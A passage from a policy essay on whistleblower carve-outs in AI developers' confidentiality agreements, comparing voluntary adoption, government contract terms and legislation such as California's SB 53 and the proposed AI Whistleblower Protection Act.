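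Someone outside the company has to check. Federal agencies mostly corrected their forms after Grassley asked inspectors general to look, and developers have no inspector general. An independent auditor could search the company's files for secrecy terms instead of relying on the inventory. Publishing every template would be cheaper still, and would let job candidates, journalists and rival companies' lawyers read them. From 1 January 2027 the California Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees, but this won't show whether contracts are lawful, because a low number of reports could mean either that the companies are safe or that their staff are afraid to report.

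There also has to be a consequence that doesn't depend on somebody being silenced, as the SEC's record shows. By November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reporting and only five over retaliation, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *GAO Report Highlights Federal Protections for Whistleblowers*. One likely reason is that a regulator can prove a clause is bad from the document alone, but needs evidence of motive to prove retaliation.

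A right to sue would help where no regulator is interested in enforcing the requirement. A missing clause rarely costs anyone money, so few people would pay a lawyer to sue over one. SB 53, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), lets courts award lawyers' fees to employees who win. A similar provision, with a fixed sum for each defective agreement, would make such cases worth bringing. A company that includes the clause voluntarily could promise to pay an employee's legal costs if it sued her over a permitted report and lost.

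### Voluntary adoption, government contracts or statute

| Route | Who it reaches | Reports of danger | Enforcement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary adoption | Companies that choose it | Yes, if the company agrees | Lawsuits for breach of contract | A company can drop it from new contracts |
| Government contracts | Contractors and subcontractors | Only if the contract includes them | Loss of federal money | May miss a parent company's researchers |
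| Statute | Every developer that fits the definition | Yes, if legislators include them | Fines or lawsuits, if legislators provide them | Slow and uncertain |

Voluntary adoption is the quickest route. In its staff policy, OpenAI has already promised much of what the clause contains, so it could add the main points to its contracts without changing its position. But the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer, and a company that adopted the clause could drop it from new agreements once public attention moved on.

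A large AI developer could make a voluntary commitment to the carve-out harder to break by including it in the catastrophic-risk plan that California's SB 53 requires it to publish and follow. The commitment would appear among the internal governance practices the plan must describe. If the company then used a contract that prevented reports of catastrophic risk, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The company could still amend the plan, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. This approach would cover only the part of the carve-out that relates to catastrophic risk, and a court might have to decide whether contract terms count as governance practices.

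The government could use its contracts to require the carve-out from companies that don't adopt it voluntarily. Federal purchasing rules already ban restrictive confidentiality agreements, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting with Entities that Require Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements* (2017) has bidders declare that they don't use them. These rules cover reports of waste, fraud and abuse on the contract. Agencies would need to extend them to reports of dangers from the model and add Congress to the permitted recipients. An agency could negotiate for the clause in prototype deals that fall outside the usual purchasing rules. The administration may be reluctant to seek these protections, since it has proposed a broad NDA for its own employees.

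Only a statute can bind every developer and give staff a remedy that doesn't depend on their employer's promise. Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which announced Grassley's AI bill, describes restrictive severance agreements and NDAs as having a chilling effect on disclosures to the government. Yet the bill would only stop companies from using a contract to waive its protections, and wouldn't make them tell anyone about those protections. It would be closer to the federal anti-gag rule if it also required a carve-out clause in every covered document and penalised companies for using a document that restricts protected reports. Sayidali and colleagues have proposed such a penalty, modelled on the SEC's rule. States could pass the same requirements sooner, but Congress might then override them.
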